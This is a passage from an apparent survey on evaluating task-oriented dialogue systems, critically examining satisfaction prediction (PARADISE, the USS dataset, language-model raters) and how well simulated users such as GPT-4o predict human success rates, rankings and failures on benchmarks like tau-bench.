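In the made-up data, success and repairs explain 92% of the variance in satisfaction, or how much ratings vary between callers. With real callers, Walker, Passonneau and Boland (2001), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*, explained only 37% across 662 conversations with travel systems. Adding measures of each utterance's purpose, such as confirming or informing, raised this by five percentage points. In the larger 2001 evaluation, with 1,242 conversations, the figure was 27%.

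Explaining 27% of the variance reduces the typical prediction error by only about 15%, compared with guessing the average rating every time. This may be enough to compare two systems over hundreds of calls, but not to tell which individual callers were unhappy.

The weights in the 2001 evaluation are also hard to interpret:

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Task duration | −0.44 |
| Words per system turn | +0.41 |
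| Task completion | +0.32 |
| Share of sentences misrecognised | −0.17 |
| System and user talking over each other | −0.15 |
| Words per user turn | +0.04 |

Callers were more satisfied when the system's turns were longer, which is odd for an efficiency measure. Walker and colleagues suggest that presenting an itinerary takes many words, so long turns may be a sign that the call was going well. If so, making the system wordier would not increase satisfaction. Removing turn length as a factor cut the variance explained to 19%. The completion measure relied partly on whether callers thought they had completed the task, so it may predict satisfaction better than an objective check would.

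Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, tested whether the weights carry over from one system to another. They ran two experiments with a weather-information service, with 76 and 68 users. A person did the speech understanding in both, but in the second a program took over deciding what to say next. The models explained 44% and 18% of the variance in satisfaction, rising to 58% and 26% after the researchers removed about 10% of the data as outliers. The main source of dissatisfaction was being told that information wasn't available in the first experiment, and the share of the system's turns spent checking earlier details in the second. The two satisfaction formulas had no predictor in common, even though the service was the same.

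The ratings may be part of the problem. PARADISE studies usually add up answers to several survey questions, such as whether the system was easy to understand and whether the caller would use it again. Hajdinjak and Mihelič cite Hone and Graham's objection that this sum is meaningless unless all the questions measure the same thing.

When users are asked to rate their satisfaction also matters. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009), which draws on 90 usability tests of computer products and services with human users, reports correlations between common measures of 0.44 to 0.60 for individual tasks, but only 0.16 to 0.24 when the satisfaction rating covered the whole test. A rating given straight after a task is therefore a better guide to how that task went.

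In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues applied the method to conversations between librarians and library users. They found that success and cost alone predicted satisfaction poorly. One of the better predictors was how often the speakers talked over each other while discussing something other than the task, presumably a sign of rapport. In the travel calls, however, talking over each other went with lower satisfaction.

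*Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, notes that researchers now use PARADISE much less because modern systems are too complex for it. Its weights would also be risky to use with a simulated user. Once a developer has the weights, the formula can score thousands of simulated conversations without more human ratings. If the simulated user front-loads information, the conversation gets shorter, and the formula would predict higher satisfaction even though the system had not improved.

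### Who gives the rating

The participants who held the conversations are the most direct source of satisfaction ratings. They know whether a wait felt long or a question was annoying, but they may interpret the survey differently or not know that the system broke a rule.

An outside annotator reads the transcript and estimates how the user felt. This is slower than using a model, but it works on existing conversations whose users never filled in a survey. The best-known collection of such ratings is the User Satisfaction Simulation (USS) dataset, which Sun and colleagues built from five existing datasets. It contains 6,800 conversations, including 1,000 each from MultiWOZ and Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD), another set of service conversations. The researchers hired 40 annotators, and at least three rated each conversation, both overall and before every user message. The annotators could not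 use the user's next message as a clue.

The five levels were:

| Rating | Definition, in brief |
|---|---|
| 1, very dissatisfied | The system neither understands nor fulfils the request |
| 2, dissatisfied | It understands the request but does not satisfy it in any way |
| 3, normal | It partly satisfies the request or explains how to fulfil it |
| 4, satisfied | It satisfies the request, but with extra information or extra turns |
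| 5, very satisfied | It satisfies the request completely and efficiently |

These definitions describe the system's actions but not the user's feelings, so a polite refusal and a rude one could both earn a 2. The scale is closer to a graded success score with a deduction for inefficiency, and a model that reproduces it well has not necessarily learned to predict how users feel. The MultiWOZ ratings are also further removed from real customers because crowd workers wrote both sides of the conversations. The annotators were estimating how satisfied a person playing a tourist would be with a person playing a clerk.

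Agreement among the annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (the equivalent of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.574. Most ratings were in the middle:

| | MultiWOZ | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 1 or 2 | 737 (6%) | 774 (6%) |
| Rated 3 | 11,141 (89%) | 11,515 (83%) |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 675 (5%) | 1,544 (11%) |

On MultiWOZ, 89% of the satisfaction ratings are 3, even though the researchers tried to select conversations in which the user showed some negative emotion. A program that always answered "3" would therefore be right 89% of the time without ever finding a dissatisfied user.

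Sun and colleagues trained several models to predict the ratings. On MultiWOZ, the best F1 score for detecting dissatisfied users was 0.24, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of dissatisfied users a model finds with the share of users it flags who are actually dissatisfied.

### Language models as satisfaction raters

A language model can act as the outside annotator without training on labelled conversations. In *Unlocking the Potential of User Feedback*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the conversation so far, the system's latest reply, a description of the satisfaction levels and up to six rated examples. ChatGPT wrote a reason and then a score. They do not specify which model was behind ChatGPT, so the result may not be about GPT-4.

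| | MultiWOZ accuracy | MultiWOZ F1 | SGD accuracy | SGD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a smaller model trained on the ratings | 85.4% | 27.1 | 77.8% | 27.0 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 61.1% | 19.1 | 51.6% | 19.4 |
| ChatGPT with examples | 78.1% | 21.1 | 72.6% | 23.6 |
| Always answering "3" (estimate) | 89% | 19 | 83% | 18 |

Hu and colleagues describe ChatGPT as comparable to the trained model, but even the trained model was less accurate than always answering "3", regardless of the conversation (last row, calculated from the USS counts). F1 here is an average over the five levels, so always answering "3" scores zero on four of them, yet the F1 of ChatGPT without examples was barely higher.

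Hu and colleagues then used ChatGPT's ratings to improve a system. They first trained the language model Flan-T5 on recorded replies. Flan-T5 then wrote new replies, ChatGPT rated them, and reinforcement learning adjusted Flan-T5 to earn higher ratings. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from how it originally wrote.

BLEU, which measures overlap with recorded replies, rose from 19.2 to 34.3 on MultiWOZ and from 19.8 to 24.6 on SGD. Five people also rated 50 replies from each of three systems on the USS scale. The new system averaged 4.25, compared with 4.09 for PPTOD and 4.07 for MTTOD. The feedback may have helped, but the raters did not score Flan-T5 without it, so the difference in satisfaction could come from using a different model. All three averages are above 4, while the USS annotators gave most replies a 3 on nearly the same kind of material. Absolute satisfaction levels from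 two groups of annotators are evidently not comparable, even when the definitions are the same.

### Testing raters with dissatisfied users

Because so few USS users are dissatisfied, Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *CAUSE*, used GPT-4 to create more examples of dissatisfaction. GPT-4 read each conversation and rewrote the system's last reply to reverse the user's expected satisfaction, making a good answer unhelpful or an unhelpful one good. Two annotators checked each rewrite, a third settled disagreements, and the researchers kept only the replies that reversed satisfaction as intended.

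GPT-4 was much better at writing bad replies than good ones. On SGD, it turned satisfaction into dissatisfaction in 86.2% of attempts, but dissatisfaction into satisfaction in only 14.5%. On MultiWOZ, the rates were 64.6% and 47.5%.

The researchers then tested four raters other than GPT-4. BERT and ASAP were trained on labelled conversations. Zephyr and Mistral, both small open language models, were given only a prompt with a few examples. The counts below are for MultiWOZ and are calculated from the accuracy and recall in the paper.

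| | Original bad replies found (of 40) | GPT-4's bad replies found (of 524) | Original good replies wrongly flagged (of 811) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ASAP | 19 | 14 | 22 |
| Zephyr | 15 | 465 | 198 |
| Mistral | 12 | 429 | 141 |

BERT classified every user as satisfied, so its accuracy was 95.3% on the original conversations and 3.5% on the rewritten ones. ASAP detected nearly half of the bad replies in the original conversations but almost none of the ones GPT-4 wrote. ASAP tracks how satisfaction changes over a conversation, and GPT-4 had changed only the last reply, so ASAP probably relied mostly on the earlier turns.

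Abolghasemi and colleagues conclude that the language models are more robust when dissatisfied users are common. The counts support this, but they also suggest that the test was too easy. Zephyr found 89% of the bad replies GPT-4 wrote but only 38% of those in the original conversations, perhaps because a reply GPT-4 writes to disappoint is more obviously bad than an ordinary failure. In the original conversations, Zephyr flagged 213 replies, of which 15 were dissatisfying, so a developer using it to find unhappy customers would have to read about 14 flagged conversations to find one.

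### Learning what satisfied users say

Lin, Neville and colleagues' *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (2024) describes their method, SPUR, in which a language model uses conversations with known ratings to write rubrics, or lists of signs that a user is satisfied or dissatisfied. The model then scores new conversations against these rubrics. Developers can see which signs led to a score, which they can't do with a model like BERT.

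*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a prompt in this style. The model outputs the numbers of the satisfaction and dissatisfaction signs it found, one of the two labels, its confidence and a one-sentence reason. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) instead subtracts the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score, giving a result between −100 and 100.

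Lin and colleagues report that SPUR was more accurate than earlier methods on conversations with general chatbots and a customer-service bot. It did less well in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), which used three labels: satisfied, neutral and dissatisfied. There, it was right about 50% of the time on MultiWOZ and 48% on SGD. SPUR has no neutral label, so the researchers counted scores near zero as neutral, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

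Rubrics of this kind are especially risky with simulated users because they rely on what users say. Wang and colleagues found that GPT models playing the user almost always give only positive feedback, whereas most people do not. A rubric that treats thanks and praise as signs of satisfaction would therefore rate nearly every simulated conversation highly, whatever the system did. Rating each reply before the user responds, as the USS annotators did, reduces this bias, but earlier thanks remain in the transcript.

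### What participants and GPT-5.1 said about the same conversations

An advantage of Zhou and colleagues' study is that the people who held the conversations also rated them. GPT-5.1 answered the same survey questions about the same conversations.

| Question | Number of options | GPT-5.1 minus people | Gap as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system feel human-like? | 3 | +1.11 | 55% |
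| Would you use it again? | 5 | +0.83 | 21% |
| Overall performance | 5 | about +0.7 | 18% |
| Did it complete the task? | 5 | −0.15 | 4% |

The human-likeness gap is very large for a question with only three possible answers, "no", "partially" and "yes". Even if GPT-5.1 had answered "yes" every time, the participants' average would have to be below "partially". GPT-5.1 rated the system slightly lower than people did on whether it had done the job, and much higher on what it was like to deal with.

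Part of the gap may come from the set-up. The system was GPT-5.2, which is closely related to the rater, and models tend to rate their own style more highly. But Zhou and colleagues found similar patterns with other models, so the similarity between system and rater can't be the only cause. Participants also saw traces of the system's tool calls, which some said made its replies look long-winded, and this may have made the system seem more like a machine.

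Newer models are not always better raters. On the survey part of Zhou and colleagues' likeness index, GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, while Claude 3 Haiku, an older and much weaker model from Anthropic, scored highest of the four, at 78.3. The participants' own score of 97.4 is remarkably high given that each had a different conversation with the system, so it may reflect agreement between group averages more than between individuals.

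The participants' answers to all eight rating questions were also distributed almost identically in conversations that passed the database check and conversations that failed it. A developer therefore can't use the τ-bench success rate to estimate satisfaction, or the reverse. Some mismatch is expected because customers don't see the policy and some tasks had wrong answers. If a developer fitted the PARADISE formula to these conversations with the database check as the success measure, success would probably get a weight close to zero.

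### Whether a simulated rating measures satisfaction

Arguably, a simulated user's rating doesn't measure satisfaction. Satisfaction is a person's response to an experience, and much of that experience lies outside the transcript. A customer who waits four minutes for a reply may be furious, but the transcript contains only the reply. A customer who needs the refund to pay rent will react differently to "five to seven business days" than one who doesn't. The model, which has not waited, paid or needed anything, produces the rating that seems likely given the text, and its training biases it toward agreeableness.

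This argument also applies, less strongly, to many human ratings. Zhou and colleagues' participants had no money at stake, and the USS annotators did not take part in the conversations they rated. But Zhou and colleagues' participants did have to read, type and wait, so their ratings reflect at least some of the time and effort that a conversation takes.

A natural reply is that a model doesn't need to feel satisfaction to predict it usefully, and that only the accuracy of its predictions matters. If its ratings reliably match those that customers would give, a developer can use them to choose between systems. The PARADISE formula doesn't feel anything either, and nobody objects to it for that reason.

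Comparing averages is a poor way to judge this, though, because different errors can produce the same gap. Suppose four customers rate their conversations 2, 3, 3 and 4. One model rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5, and another rates all four a 4. Both models' averages are one point too high. The first model ranks the conversations correctly, and subtracting one point would fix its ratings. The second model's ratings don't distinguish better conversations from worse ones. GPT-5.1's gap of 0.83 on willingness to reuse the system could come from either kind of error.

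To support the reply, researchers would need ratings from the people who held the conversations, preferably customers with a real need, and would have to check whether the model gives high and low ratings to the same conversations as those people did. The sample would need many people who were dissatisfied because of ordinary failures, rather than failures GPT-4 wrote on purpose. The model should predict ratings better than simple methods, such as always giving the most common rating or using only success and length. It should also rank several systems in the same order as people do, including systems that weren't used to choose the prompt.

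A model that passed these tests on human conversations might still fail on simulated ones, where the user is more polite, gives more details at once and rarely complains. Researchers could check this by having people rate a sample of the simulated conversations too, though these ratings would come from outside annotators because no customer took part.

Existing studies provide only part of this evidence. Hu and colleagues and Abolghasemi and colleagues compared models with annotators, not with the users themselves. Zhou and colleagues had ratings from the users, but their average gaps and errors do not show whether GPT-5.1 could identify the unhappy participants.

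## Whether success in simulation predicts success with people

A developer who tests a dialogue system with a simulated user may want the results to predict any of three things about use by people: the success rate, the ranking of several systems, or the particular tasks that fail. A company deciding whether a system is ready for customers needs an accurate success rate. A company choosing between two versions needs only the correct ranking, and engineers deciding what to fix need the same tasks to fail in simulation as with people.

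If simulated and human results matched exactly on every task, the success rates and system rankings would match too. In practice they match only roughly, so a simulation can rank systems correctly while getting their success rates wrong, or the reverse. Suppose System A succeeds 60% of the time with people and System B 50%. If the simulated rates are 85% and 75%, the ranking is right but both rates are 25 points too high. If they are 54% and 56%, both rates are within six points of the human figures but the ranking is wrong. A system can also have the same success rate in both tests but fail on different tasks. If it fails tasks 1 to 4 out of ten with people and tasks 7 to 10 with the simulated user, both success rates are 60%, but the results agree only on tasks 5 and 6.

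### Early comparisons of rankings

Davidson and colleagues had eight people hold 1,165 conversations with two dialogue systems, PPTOD and SOLOIST, using goals from MultiWOZ. They also tested both systems with their own simulated user, which ran on GPT-NeoX-20B, and with an existing one called TUS.

| Success rate | PPTOD | SOLOIST |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B simulator | 25.0% | 23.4% |
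| TUS | 63.7% | 60.4% |

People succeeded much more often with SOLOIST, while both simulated users did slightly better with PPTOD. TUS's average success rate across the two systems was about 62%, close to the 64% for people, but a developer who relied on TUS would have chosen PPTOD, the worse system for people.

The simulators' slightly higher success rates with PPTOD may be due to chance. The paper also reports a 20.9% success rate for the GPT-NeoX simulator with PPTOD, and its two figures for this pairing differ by more than the 1.6 points separating the systems. It is safer to conclude that neither simulator detected a 15-point difference. The researchers asked the human participants, who regularly worked on data collection for the study's sponsor, to add complications such as changing a detail partway through, so their task differed slightly from the simulators'. Neither simulator used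 a GPT-4 model.

*Exploring ReAct Prompting for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Elizabeth, Veyret and colleagues, 2025) used GPT models as the system under test. It compared a handcrafted system, which followed fixed rules and filled in reply templates, with systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using ReAct, a way of prompting a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searching a database. Each system held 1,000 conversations with a simulated user. Twenty volunteers then held 95 conversations with the handcrafted system, 95 with the GPT-3.5 system and none with the GPT-4 system.

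| | Handcrafted | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the simulated user | 83.8% | 28.2% | 43.6% |
| Success reported by people | 60.0% | 50.5% | – |
| Satisfaction reported by people | 54.1% | 65.5% | – |

The handcrafted system led in success rate by almost 56 points in simulation but by less than 10 with people. With people, it had 57 successes to the GPT-3.5 system's 48, a difference that could easily be chance. People were still more satisfied with the GPT-3.5 system, and Elizabeth and colleagues suggest that its fluent, confident replies made up for its failures. A developer who tested only in simulation would probably have abandoned the system that people preferred.

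The simulated user here was an agenda-based program. The researchers had first tried a language model, but it could not end conversations properly and sometimes took the system's role. *Do Large Language Models with Reasoning and Acting Meet the Needs* (2024), the first version of the study, acknowledges that the program's language-understanding component may have misread the GPT systems' replies. The handcrafted system's templates were probably easier for it to interpret. The two success rates were also measured differently, since software scored the simulated conversations and the volunteers judged their own.

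### Rankings of assistants and recommenders

Researchers often measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Five systems make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking leaves nine pairs in the same order and reverses one, which gives (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Davidson and colleagues had only one pair, and both of their simulators reversed it, so both score −1, however small the simulated difference.

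*Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* applies this measure to systems that recommend items through conversation. A language-model user's ranking of the systems was closer than an agenda-based user's to the ranking based on real users' satisfaction. The language-model user generally ranked systems with the same underlying architecture well but struggled with a more varied set. The ReAct comparison may have a similar problem, because a rule-based system and a GPT system fail in different ways and a simulated user may cope better with one kind of failure than the other.

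The largest test of rankings with a GPT-4 model as the user is *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which covers tutoring and writing. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers solved maths problems or wrote documents with one of nine assistants, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played users with the same assistants and also served as the judge that rated the results. The researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the workers' and GPT-4o's ratings, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

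| Correlation with human ratings | Tutoring | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o user, without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o user, with a profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o judging the human conversations | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The profiles described traits such as how much a person wrote and how they gave feedback. They improved the ranking noticeably, but GPT-4o had extracted each one from a real person's conversation, so a developer needs human conversations before using this method. Some of the remaining disagreement seems to come from the judge, because GPT-4o did not fully reproduce the human ranking even when it rated real people's conversations (last row).

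These correlations may overstate how well GPT-4o ranks the assistants themselves. If every assistant gets lower ratings on hard problems, agreement about which problems are hard raises the correlation. On the writing tasks, people rated all the assistants similarly except for two small Phi-3 models, so identifying those two would account for much of the agreement. The tasks also have no database or company policy, so the results may not carry over to a booking system.

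People also get different results from one another. In 35% of pairs of workers given the same assistant and maths problem, one reached the correct answer and the other did not. A simulated user therefore can't be expected to match every person's result.

Rankings also need a trustworthy reference. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes a score that uses Kendall's tau to compare a simulated ranking with a reference ranking based on real users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels the users' reactions for both rankings. Acceptances and the end of the conversation count in the system's favour, even if the user leaves in frustration, while corrections and rejections count against it. High agreement would therefore suggest that simulated and real users react similarly according to Claude's labels, which is weaker evidence than agreement with the users' own ratings.

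### Human users in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o as a simulated user predicts how often people succeed on τ-bench when GPT-4o is also the system under test. They ran each shop task five times with the simulated user and sorted the tasks into six groups by number of successes, from zero to five. They chose three tasks from each group, 18 in all.

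The human participants lived in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. Participants in the other countries were all aged 18 to 34. The researchers recruited about 40 people from each of those countries and about 40 for each US combination of dialect and age group, but found only 22 African American Vernacular English speakers aged 55 or over. Each person attempted four tasks, two from the harder groups and two from the easier ones. The scenarios contained no names or moods, and each supplied an opening line with the customer's email address.

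Seshadri and colleagues measured the mismatch with the outcome calibration error:

error = w₁ × |h₁ − s₁| + w₂ × |h₂ − s₂| + … + w₆ × |h₆ − s₆|

For each difficulty group, h is the success rate with people, s is the success rate with simulated users, and w is the group's share of the human conversations. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so an overestimate in one group can't cancel an underestimate in another. An error of 0 means the rates match in every group.

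For US participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points. The largest gap was in the hardest group, where GPT-4o never succeeded with the simulated user but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. In the group with a simulated success rate of 60%, people succeeded 39.0% of the time. The six groups had roughly equal weight, given how the researchers assigned tasks. If the weights were exactly equal, these two gaps would contribute (30.8 + 21.0) / 6, or about 8.6 points of the error. The simulated user would then have done better than people in the other four groups, by about 10 points on average.

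### How grouping the tasks affects the error

Part of this error probably arises because Seshadri and colleagues grouped tasks by their results in five runs, which give only a rough estimate of difficulty. A task with a true simulated success rate of 20% will fail all five runs with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and land in the 0% group. When anyone attempts it again, its success rate will tend to rise because it can't fall below zero. Likewise, tasks that succeeded in all five runs will tend to do worse later. Seshadri and colleagues do not discuss this effect, which is called regression to the mean.

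A calculation that is not in the paper gives an idea of its size. Suppose people and simulated users had the same chance of success on each task, and the true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The expected success rate on a new attempt would be (successes in five runs + 1) / 7.

| Successes in five runs | Rate used for the group | Expected rate on a new attempt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
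| 0 | 0% | 14% | 14 points |
| 1 | 20% | 29% | 9 points |
| 2 | 40% | 43% | 3 points |
| 3 | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
| 4 | 80% | 71% | 9 points |
| 5 | 100% | 86% | 14 points |

The average gap is about 8.6 points, so even a perfect simulated user would appear to have more than half of the reported 15.1-point error. If the true rates cluster towards 0% and 100% instead of being spread evenly, the average gap would be smaller, at about 5 points under one common statistical assumption. In either case, part of the reported error does not come from differences between people and GPT-4o.

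Regression to the mean doesn't fully explain these results. In the hardest group, people succeeded about twice as often as the calculation predicts. In the 60% group, the expected change is only a few points, which can't account for the 39.0%. But that group contains only three tasks, so one task that people found unusually confusing could have produced much of the gap.

The choice of tasks also determines the overall simulated success rate. The tasks came from six equally sized groups with simulated success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, so the average had to be 50%. People in the United States succeeded 45.2% of the time, but the 4.8-point difference is not evidence that simulation inflates success, because a different selection of tasks would have given a different simulated average.

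The same uncertainty affects a follow-up test in which the researchers told the simulated user to be less polite. After five new runs, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty group, which Seshadri and colleagues attribute to the new prompt. Under either of the assumptions above, we would expect about 10 or 11 tasks to move even with the original prompt. Running the original prompt five more times would have separated the effect of politeness from chance. It would also have given a fairer simulated success rate for each group, because the researchers could have used the first five runs to choose the tasks and the new runs to measure success.

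### Dialect, age and country

The differences between groups of people are better supported, because each group had the same 18 tasks and the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results.

| US participants | Success, Standard American English | Calibration error | Success, African American Vernacular English | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 50.6% | 11.7 | 39.4% | 20.3 |
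| 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 | 33.4% | 20.5 |

Speakers of African American Vernacular English had a success rate 11 percentage points lower than speakers of Standard American English, and nearly 19 points lower among people aged 55 or over. The overall difference remained in a statistical model that accounted for age, education, experience with AI, task difficulty and the fact that each person contributed several conversations. The model estimated that the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. The size of the gap among older people is less certain because that group had only 22 people.

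A developer who tested only with GPT-4o would not have seen this disparity, since a single simulated customer produces one success rate for everyone. The two calibration errors are not independent evidence of the disparity, because with the simulated average fixed at 50%, a group with a lower success rate will usually have a larger error.

The study doesn't show what caused the difference. The system took the right action with the wrong details in 39% of conversations with African American Vernacular English speakers, compared with 25% for the other group. The system may have misunderstood these speakers more often, or the speakers may have left out or misread more of the instructions. Because the researchers recruited by race and dialect together, they also can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between the two groups.

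Success rates in the other countries were similar, at 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria. They did not differ statistically significantly from each other or from the rate for US participants of the same age. Calibration errors ranged from 15.6 to 18.9.

Seshadri and colleagues also gave the simulated user a typical local name and a home city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, barely changed for Nigeria and rose by 8.6 points for Kenya. They saw no obvious local language or cultural references in the conversations. They regrouped the tasks after each set of runs, so changes of this size may partly be noise. Giving a model a nationality evidently doesn't make it a reliable substitute for people from that country.

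### Matching success without matching style

Zhou and colleagues used more tasks, 165, and a newer system, GPT-5.2, which succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. All four models trained to imitate users or human conversation produced success rates below the human one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, so a lower success rate is not evidence that a simulated user is more realistic.

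They also calculated an outcome calibration error, but grouped tasks differently. They measured a task's difficulty by its average success rate across all the simulated users, so each task stayed in the same group whichever model they were scoring. This greatly reduces the regression problem, because one model's lucky runs have little effect on an average over 31 models.

The table compares this error, here as a fraction, with each model's score for human-like communication style, part of the likeness index.

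| Simulated user | Style score (100 = same as people) | Outcome calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with one another | 87.4 | 0.081 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.5 | 0.087 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 0.172 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9 | 0.339 |

GPT-4o had the lowest error of the 16 simulators in the paper's main results, though three others did slightly better in the full list of 31. Its lead over several models is too small to mean much. GPT-5, for instance, scored 0.102, and both models' errors varied by about 0.02 depending on which group of people the researchers compared them with. GPT-4o's error is close to the 0.081 error between groups of people. Chance alone could produce an error of roughly that size, because each group had only one conversation per task.

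Across all 31 models, a human-like style barely predicts calibration. The ten models with the most human-like style have an average error of 0.134, compared with 0.137 for the ten with the least human-like style. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the least human-like styles but matches human success rates as well as another group of people does.

This separation makes sense for database tasks because a polite sentence containing a name and zip code gives the system the same information as a bare "Daiki Johnson 80273". Style affects the outcome only if it changes the information the system receives or the actions it takes. Differences can also cancel out, as when a simulated user gives details early but fails to follow some instructions. A new system that asks better questions could change that balance.

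The 0.096 for GPT-4o (9.6 points) is not directly comparable with the 15.1 points that Seshadri and colleagues found, because the studies used different systems, tasks, participants and grouping methods. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o had become a better simulated user. Each study tested only one system with people, so they provide no evidence on whether GPT-4o would rank two customer-service systems correctly.

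### The same failures on the same tasks

The outcome calibration error can also be low when the simulated user and people fail on different tasks. Suppose a difficulty group contains two tasks, and people succeed only on the first while the simulated user succeeds only on the second. Both success rates are 50%, so the group adds nothing to the error, even though the outcomes differ on both tasks.

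Seshadri and colleagues looked at who caused the failures. They read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty.

| Main cause of failure | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| The system | 22 | 11 |
| The user | 18 | 28 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Something else | 4 | 1 |

The system caused about half of the failures with simulated users but only a quarter of those with people. An engineer working from the simulated failures might concentrate on the system's mistakes and overlook what confuses customers. The researchers assigned the causes themselves, and it is not always clear whether a mistake was the user's or the system's.

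Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared simulated and human outcomes task by task. They had simulated users attempt the tasks from 483 of the human conversations in Zhou and colleagues' study, using the same system. They measured the gap in overall success and also averaged two F1 scores, one for successes and one for failures. An average of 1 means that every simulated outcome matched the human one. Randomly guessing "success" 61% of the time, which is the human success rate, would score about 0.5.

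The researchers compared a standard simulated user with versions that also had a persona, a written description of how the user behaves. PPol writes personas designed to be realistic, while RealUserSim extracts them from recorded conversations. CUE, the researchers' own method, converts a recorded conversation into a list of numbers representing the person's behaviour and style, then turns those numbers into instructions for the model.

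| | GPT-5.4 Mini: gap in success rate | GPT-5.4 Mini: matching outcomes (F1) | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite: gap in success rate | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite: matching outcomes (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 9 points | 0.56 | 21 points | 0.56 |
| PPol | 22 points | 0.51 | 34 points | 0.42 |
| RealUserSim | 11 points | 0.56 | 32 points | 0.46 |
| CUE | 9 points | 0.57 | 12 points | 0.62 |

Without a persona, both models predicted individual outcomes only slightly better than guessing. GPT-5.4 Mini still came within nine points of the human success rate, so its overall rate was fairly accurate even though it was poor at predicting which conversations would fail.

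These scores have no human benchmark, however, and people also get different results on the same task. If every task had a 61% chance of success with any person, even a perfect simulated user would score about 0.5, because nobody could predict which attempts would fail. Comparing two people's outcomes on each task would show how much simulated users could improve. Zhou and colleagues had three people attempt each task, so the data for this comparison exist.

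Personas that made simulated conversations seem more human often made their outcomes less like those of conversations with real people. A language-model judge almost always recognised GPT-5.4 Mini as a simulated user when it had no persona, and did so much less often with PPol, but PPol more than doubled the gap in success rate between simulated and real users. Kantharuban and Mueller suggest that a persona can change how difficult the task is or how cooperative the user seems. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that their more human-like prompt for GPT-5 mini worsened its calibration.

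CUE personas did better than the others, especially with Gemini, but their advantage may be partly artificial. For this test, CUE built each persona from the same finished human conversation that the simulation was meant to reproduce. The researchers tried to remove information about the task and its outcome, but acknowledge that some may remain. With Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, CUE personas did worse than no persona, scoring 0.46 compared with 0.50.

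Even when the system was at fault with both simulated users and people, it did not always fail in the same ways. With GPT-5.4 Mini and no persona, about 24% of the system's failures would need to be in a different category, such as a wrong tool call, to match the mix seen with people. Kantharuban and Mueller also used a single system, and they note that researchers still need human studies of several systems to show whether better calibration preserves rankings.

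### Role-players and real customers

In all the studies of booking and customer service described here, the people were participants acting out a task. Davidson and colleagues used experienced data collectors, Elizabeth and colleagues used unpaid volunteers from their own institution, and Zhou and colleagues used crowd workers in the United States. A simulated user that matched one of these groups might not match another.

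People acting out a task can be less likely to succeed than real customers. In one of the shop tasks that Seshadri and colleagues used, the customer has $1,131 left on a card but has placed an order for more than $1,160. The participant must ask first about splitting the payment, then cancelling the most expensive item, then switching everything to the cheapest versions, and finally cancelling the order. Someone reading this from a screen can easily skip a step, and the database check may then record a failure. A customer who really had $1,131 left would be unlikely to forget the problem. Some of the 28 failures attributed to people may be mistakes in following the script, which would make the system look worse than it would in a real shop.

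Other parts of the set-up make success more likely. Participants in that study had the right email address in front of them and instructions to begin with it. A real customer may have ordered under an old address or not know which details matter. Participants also had a reason to finish every task, while a customer can give up and telephone the shop. It isn't clear which effects are larger, so these studies don't show whether the success rate would be higher or lower with customers than with role-players.

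One advantage of role-play is that the researchers wrote the task, so they know the correct outcome and can apply the same database check to people and simulated users. With real customers, someone would have to work out afterwards what each customer wanted and whether the company's policy allowed it.

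## How far the scores depend on the model and the run

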